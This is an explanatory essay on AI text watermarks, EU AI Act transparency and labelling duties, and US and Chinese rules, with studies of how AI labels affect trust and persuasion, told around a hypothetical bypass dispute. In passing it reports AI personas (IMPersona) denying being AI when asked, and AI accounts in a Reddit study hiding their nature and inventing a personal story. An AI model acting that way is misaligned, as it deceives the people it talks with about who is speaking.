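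OpenAI says it restricts its detector partly because of the risk of false positives and missed marks. The restriction does stop teachers from running a whole class's essays through the detector and punishing the students it flags. But Anthropic's list of eligible organisations includes educational ones, so a school may be able to test a student's essay when the student can't. Someone accused on the basis of a watermark should at least be able to have the test repeated, see the score rather than a yes or no, and learn how often the detector is wrong on texts of that length. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published how it calibrated its detector, and they call for accredited outside audits.

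Some users also feared that a watermark would identify them. Anthropic denies this, and the published version of SynthID-Text contains no information about the user. However, a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could tell whether a company was doing so. Separate keys would make it easier to find whoever had a model write a letter in Anthony Clewis's name, but they would also make it easier to find a refinery worker who had used the same model to criticise an employer anonymously.

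### Whose opinion a marked text states

The evidence for a watermark is spread over the whole text, so changing one word barely weakens it. If Claude writes a 300-word letter in favour of the bypass and someone replaces "support" with "oppose" in the few places that matter, the mark will probably survive even though the letter now states the opposite opinion. Puccetti discusses this as a way of making a provider seem responsible for something its model didn't write. Such an edit can also mislead anyone who takes the mark as evidence about the opinion.

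Suppose three letters against the bypass arrive with Keller's signature, all carrying Claude's watermark. For the first, Keller listed her reasons and Claude turned them into prose. For the second, her assistant asked Claude for a letter and she signed it without reading it. For the third, an opponent who wanted to embarrass her had Claude write the letter and sent it without her knowledge. The detector would correctly report for each letter that Claude was probably involved, but only the first clearly gives Keller's opinion.

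An air board that discarded every marked comment would lose the Spanish-speaking resident's letter and keep one that a lobbyist had typed by hand and signed "Anthony Clewis". It would do better to use marks to choose which comments to investigate. If 3,000 comments from one platform carried the same company's mark, the board would have good reason to ask some of the people named on them whether they agreed with the comments.

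## Labels that tell readers a machine wrote the text

Ordinary readers can't test a letter or an article for a watermark, but since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has also required two kinds of notice that anyone can read. Chatbot suppliers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and publishers must label some AI-written texts. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the legal wording, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

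### Talking to a machine

Article 50(1) requires the provider, meaning whoever supplies the system under their own name, to design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. The only general exception is for cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission reads the exception as requiring that there be "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant open only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot for consumers does not.

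The notice has to appear where people will see it. A banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" would qualify, but a clause in the terms of use, an invisible watermark or the word "assistant" would not. One clear notice is usually enough, although the Commission expects reminders in some situations, such as when people seek legal, financial or health advice. A system must also identify itself as AI when someone asks. The programs in *IMPersona*, which stayed in character when friends asked "Are you AI?", would break this rule if a company offered them to the public.

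The act exempts AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study that tests whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A team in the EU could therefore probably conceal from a debate forum's users that its accounts were AI, as the Zurich team did on Reddit, without breaching Article 50(1). It would still have to follow research ethics and data protection law.

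The duty to disclose AI covers only direct interaction with it. If a customer service worker drafts a reply with AI and sends it, nobody has to tell the customer about the AI. But a company isn't exempt just because an employee could have stepped in. AI agents that handle someone's correspondence or bookings must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for.

### Labelling published text

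Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI in their professional activity, to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission counts a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, so private correspondence is excluded. Informing the public includes giving opinions as well as facts, and local politics is a matter of public interest. An AI-written article about Maria Keller's bypass would therefore need a label, but an AI-written fantasy novel would not.

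Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. Neither is a platform that only carries other people's texts, or a company that hires an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI.

The label must be clear to every reader from the start. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers an optional EU icon for labelling. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a comparison of the rules by the law firm Orrick, one version of the icon reads "AI generated" and another reads "AI modified", for human work that AI has partly changed. In user tests, people understood the icons significantly better when they included such words.

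Under the code, publishers can put the label above the text, near the headline, or in the colophon, where a publication lists its staff and address. The colophon is an odd choice because few readers look there, and notices that are easy to miss don't meet the guidelines.

The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the deployers' section of this voluntary code, including the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi.

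### When an editor takes responsibility

A publisher can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Stan objects that this allows a wholly AI-written article to appear unlabelled as long as a named human signs it off.

Text written entirely by a machine can qualify for the exception to labelling, but only if a person does more than sign off on it. The European Commission expects reviewers to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or having another AI system do the review does not count. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Show your work* (2026) adds that approval means little if the reviewer has no real power to change or reject the text. If AI substantially rewrites the article after the review, the publisher loses the exception.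 According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), news organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

The exception makes sense if the main concern is accountability, since readers can complain to a responsible editor however the text was produced. It makes less sense if readers want to know whose opinion they are reading, because an editor can check every fact in a leading article whose argument came from a machine. Readers also can't tell whether the review was careful, because the article has no label either way.

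### A deepfake needs a picture or a voice

The act has a separate rule for deepfakes, which it defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Tech Policy Press points out that this definition excludes text, so even a statement that closely imitates Keller's writing style is not a deepfake.

If a lobbying firm uses a clone of Keller's voice to announce that she supports the bypass, it must label the recording even if an editor has reviewed it, because the editorial exception covers only text. If the firm publishes the same words as a written statement, the text rule applies, whether or not the statement copies Keller's style or carries her name.

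Treating recordings more strictly than text is partly reasonable. People could always type a false statement and put someone's name under it, but a convincing fake voice used to be hard to make. Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could dismiss a written report of a scandal much more easily than a video, which suggests that a fake video would be harder for its victim to deny. But Keller may suffer the same harm from either version if her voters believe it.

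### A column, an email and a chatbot

Both duties concern whether a machine was involved, not whether the person named holds the opinions stated. They therefore give uneven protection against misattribution.

Suppose a news site has AI write a column in which Keller supports the bypass, and publishes it under her name without asking her. Article 50(1) doesn't apply, because readers are not interacting with the system. Article 50(4) does, and the site should not be able to use the editorial exception, because anyone who properly checked the facts would have asked whether Keller wrote the column. But even if the column were correctly labelled, readers could still assume that Keller had used AI to write down her own views. If a private citizen had AI write the column and posted it on social media for fun, neither duty would apply.

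Even within the EU, neither duty would usually cover an email sent to a regulator in a resident's name, such as the one attributed to Anthony Clewis, which he didn't write. Article 50(4) doesn't cover it because it is private correspondence, and Article 50(1) doesn't cover it if a person has AI write the email, then reviews and sends it.

The answer changes if an AI agent handles the correspondence itself, because the disclosure rule would require the agent to name the campaign behind the email. This requirement comes closer than anything else in either duty to forbidding the use of Clewis's name, but a campaign could avoid it by having its staff review and send the emails.

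A chatbot that speaks as a named expert falls under Article 50(1), so its provider must tell users that they are talking to AI. The expert's name and photograph make that less obvious. Article 50(4) normally doesn't apply, because only the user who asked sees the answer. If the chatbot also spoke in a clone of the expert's voice, the deepfake rule could apply. Users wouldn't learn from these notices whether the expert had agreed to take part or would give the same advice. The question of consent falls under publicity law.

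### California and China

California's bot law, which didn't cover the air board emails, is much narrower than the EU's rules. It has been in force since July 2019, applies only to sales and elections, and doesn't hold people liable if they clearly disclose that they are using a bot. It defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated. A researcher reviewed the Zurich accounts' comments, so the law might not have covered those accounts even if they had been selling something.

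China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to AI services, users and platforms. AI services must add visible labels to text that could confuse or mislead the public, and hidden labels to file metadata. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for hidden labels and warn readers when they find one, when a user declares AI content, or when they detect other signs of it.

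| | EU | California's bot law | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers, and professional users who publish | People who use bots | AI services, platforms and users |
| Are private individuals bound? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must there be an intent to mislead? | No | Yes | No |
| Who enforces the rules | Mainly national market surveillance authorities | Mainly the state attorney general, through unfair competition law | The internet regulator and other government departments |

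The EU's maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small firms. A local news site with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000. Anyone can complain to an authority about a missing label. California's bot law sets no penalty of its own, and China's labelling rules refer to penalties in other laws.

China's approach has the advantage of not depending entirely on the person who posts the text. But text copied from a chatbot into a post loses any label stored in the original file. If the user declares nothing, the platform has to judge from the wording and may wrongly label text written by people. A rule that covers private users also gives the state more control over what they post, which is a good reason for the EU not to copy it.

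### Readers believe the label and the argument

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label changes how people respond to a political argument. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

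The messages shifted participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message or whether they would share it.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect. If the three groups were equal in size and individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 2.4 points. A label that reduced a ten-point shift to eight could easily have gone unnoticed. But the chatbot study discussed with the Reddit experiment also found little or no effect, so a large effect seems unlikely for messages of this kind.

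This doesn't mean the labels failed, since the reasons for paying student athletes are the same whoever lists them. A label should matter more when an argument relies on an invented life story, as the false shelter worker's did on Reddit, but Gallegos and colleagues did not test arguments of that kind.

The study's human label is just as relevant to misattribution. Participants generally believed it even though a machine had written every message, so people may accept false labels as readily as true ones.

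### The cost of being honest

Labels sometimes reduce trust. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants judged headlines with an AI label to be less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or a machine had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect.

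Labels may hurt headlines more than policy messages because headlines present a claim without the reasons for it, so readers have to rely more on the source. Altay and Gilardi found that participants took "AI-generated" to mean that a machine had written the headline without human supervision. Separate icons for generated and modified text might reduce that misunderstanding if readers notice the difference.

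Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found a similar penalty for people who admit using AI. Across 13 experiments, participants trusted these people less than those who disclosed nothing. Participants trusted people even less when somebody else exposed their use of AI.

Someone who cares only about being trusted can therefore do better by staying silent. If admitting the use of AI costs $d$ in trust and exposure costs $e$, silence is the better gamble as long as the chance $q$ of exposure satisfies

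$$q<\frac{d}{e}.$$

If disclosing machine authorship lowers trust by three points and being exposed lowers it by five, for example, staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. Fines make exposure worse, but this helps only if authorities have some chance of finding the missing labels. The editorial exception offers publishers a better way to avoid the penalty, because they can lawfully omit the label after a proper review. This encourages them to review their texts, but it also encourages them to claim a review when they have only glanced at the text.

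### What readers infer from a missing label

When some texts carry labels, readers may draw conclusions about the texts that don't. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached fact-checking warnings to some false headlines. Participants who saw these warnings rated the false headlines without them as more accurate than participants who saw no warnings did.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) studied over 1,300 participants in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. When AI-made images carried labels, people found false claims more credible if an unlabeled human-made image accompanied them. The same may well happen with text, although these participants judged images.

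A reader can reasonably take an unlabelled text for human. Suppose that people wrote 700 of 1,000 articles and machines wrote 300. Publishers label 200 of the machine-written articles and leave 100 unlabelled, 80 because an editor reviewed them and 20 because they are meant to deceive. People wrote 70% of all the articles, but 87.5% of the 800 unlabelled ones. The share of deceptive articles also rises, from 2% to 2.5%, because the labelled articles were all honest. A missing label therefore gives the reader good reason to be more confident that a human wrote the article, but not that it is honest.

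### Rules that deceivers ignore

Someone who forges a letter from Clewis won't put an AI label on it. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that if a bad actor removes the marks from a deepfake recording and spreads it without a label, it may be hard to establish who is liable under the act. EU authorities may also be unable to reach an anonymous operator outside the EU, even where the act applies.

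But most machine-written text isn't meant to deceive. A bank's chatbot or a news site's automated summaries can still mislead people about who is speaking, but the companies behind them can be traced and have revenue to lose. Labels are most likely to appear, and to correct a mistake, in cases like these.

The labelling duty can also help against some professional deceivers. California's bot law requires an official to show that someone meant to mislead people about a sale or a vote. Under Article 50(4), the official only has to show that a firm used AI to write a text on a public matter and published it without a label or a proper review, even if every sentence was true. The official still needs evidence that a machine wrote the text, which could come from the firm's records or a watermark.

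Like a watermark, an "AI-generated" label doesn't show whether Keller had any part in a column under her name, so a notice that did would help her more. The EU already expects AI agents to disclose whom they represent. If publishers had to do the same for AI-written statements in a real person's name, the label could read "Written by AI for the Bypass Campaign; Maria Keller has not approved this text". A forger would leave this label off too, but an honest publisher would have to ask Keller before printing her name.
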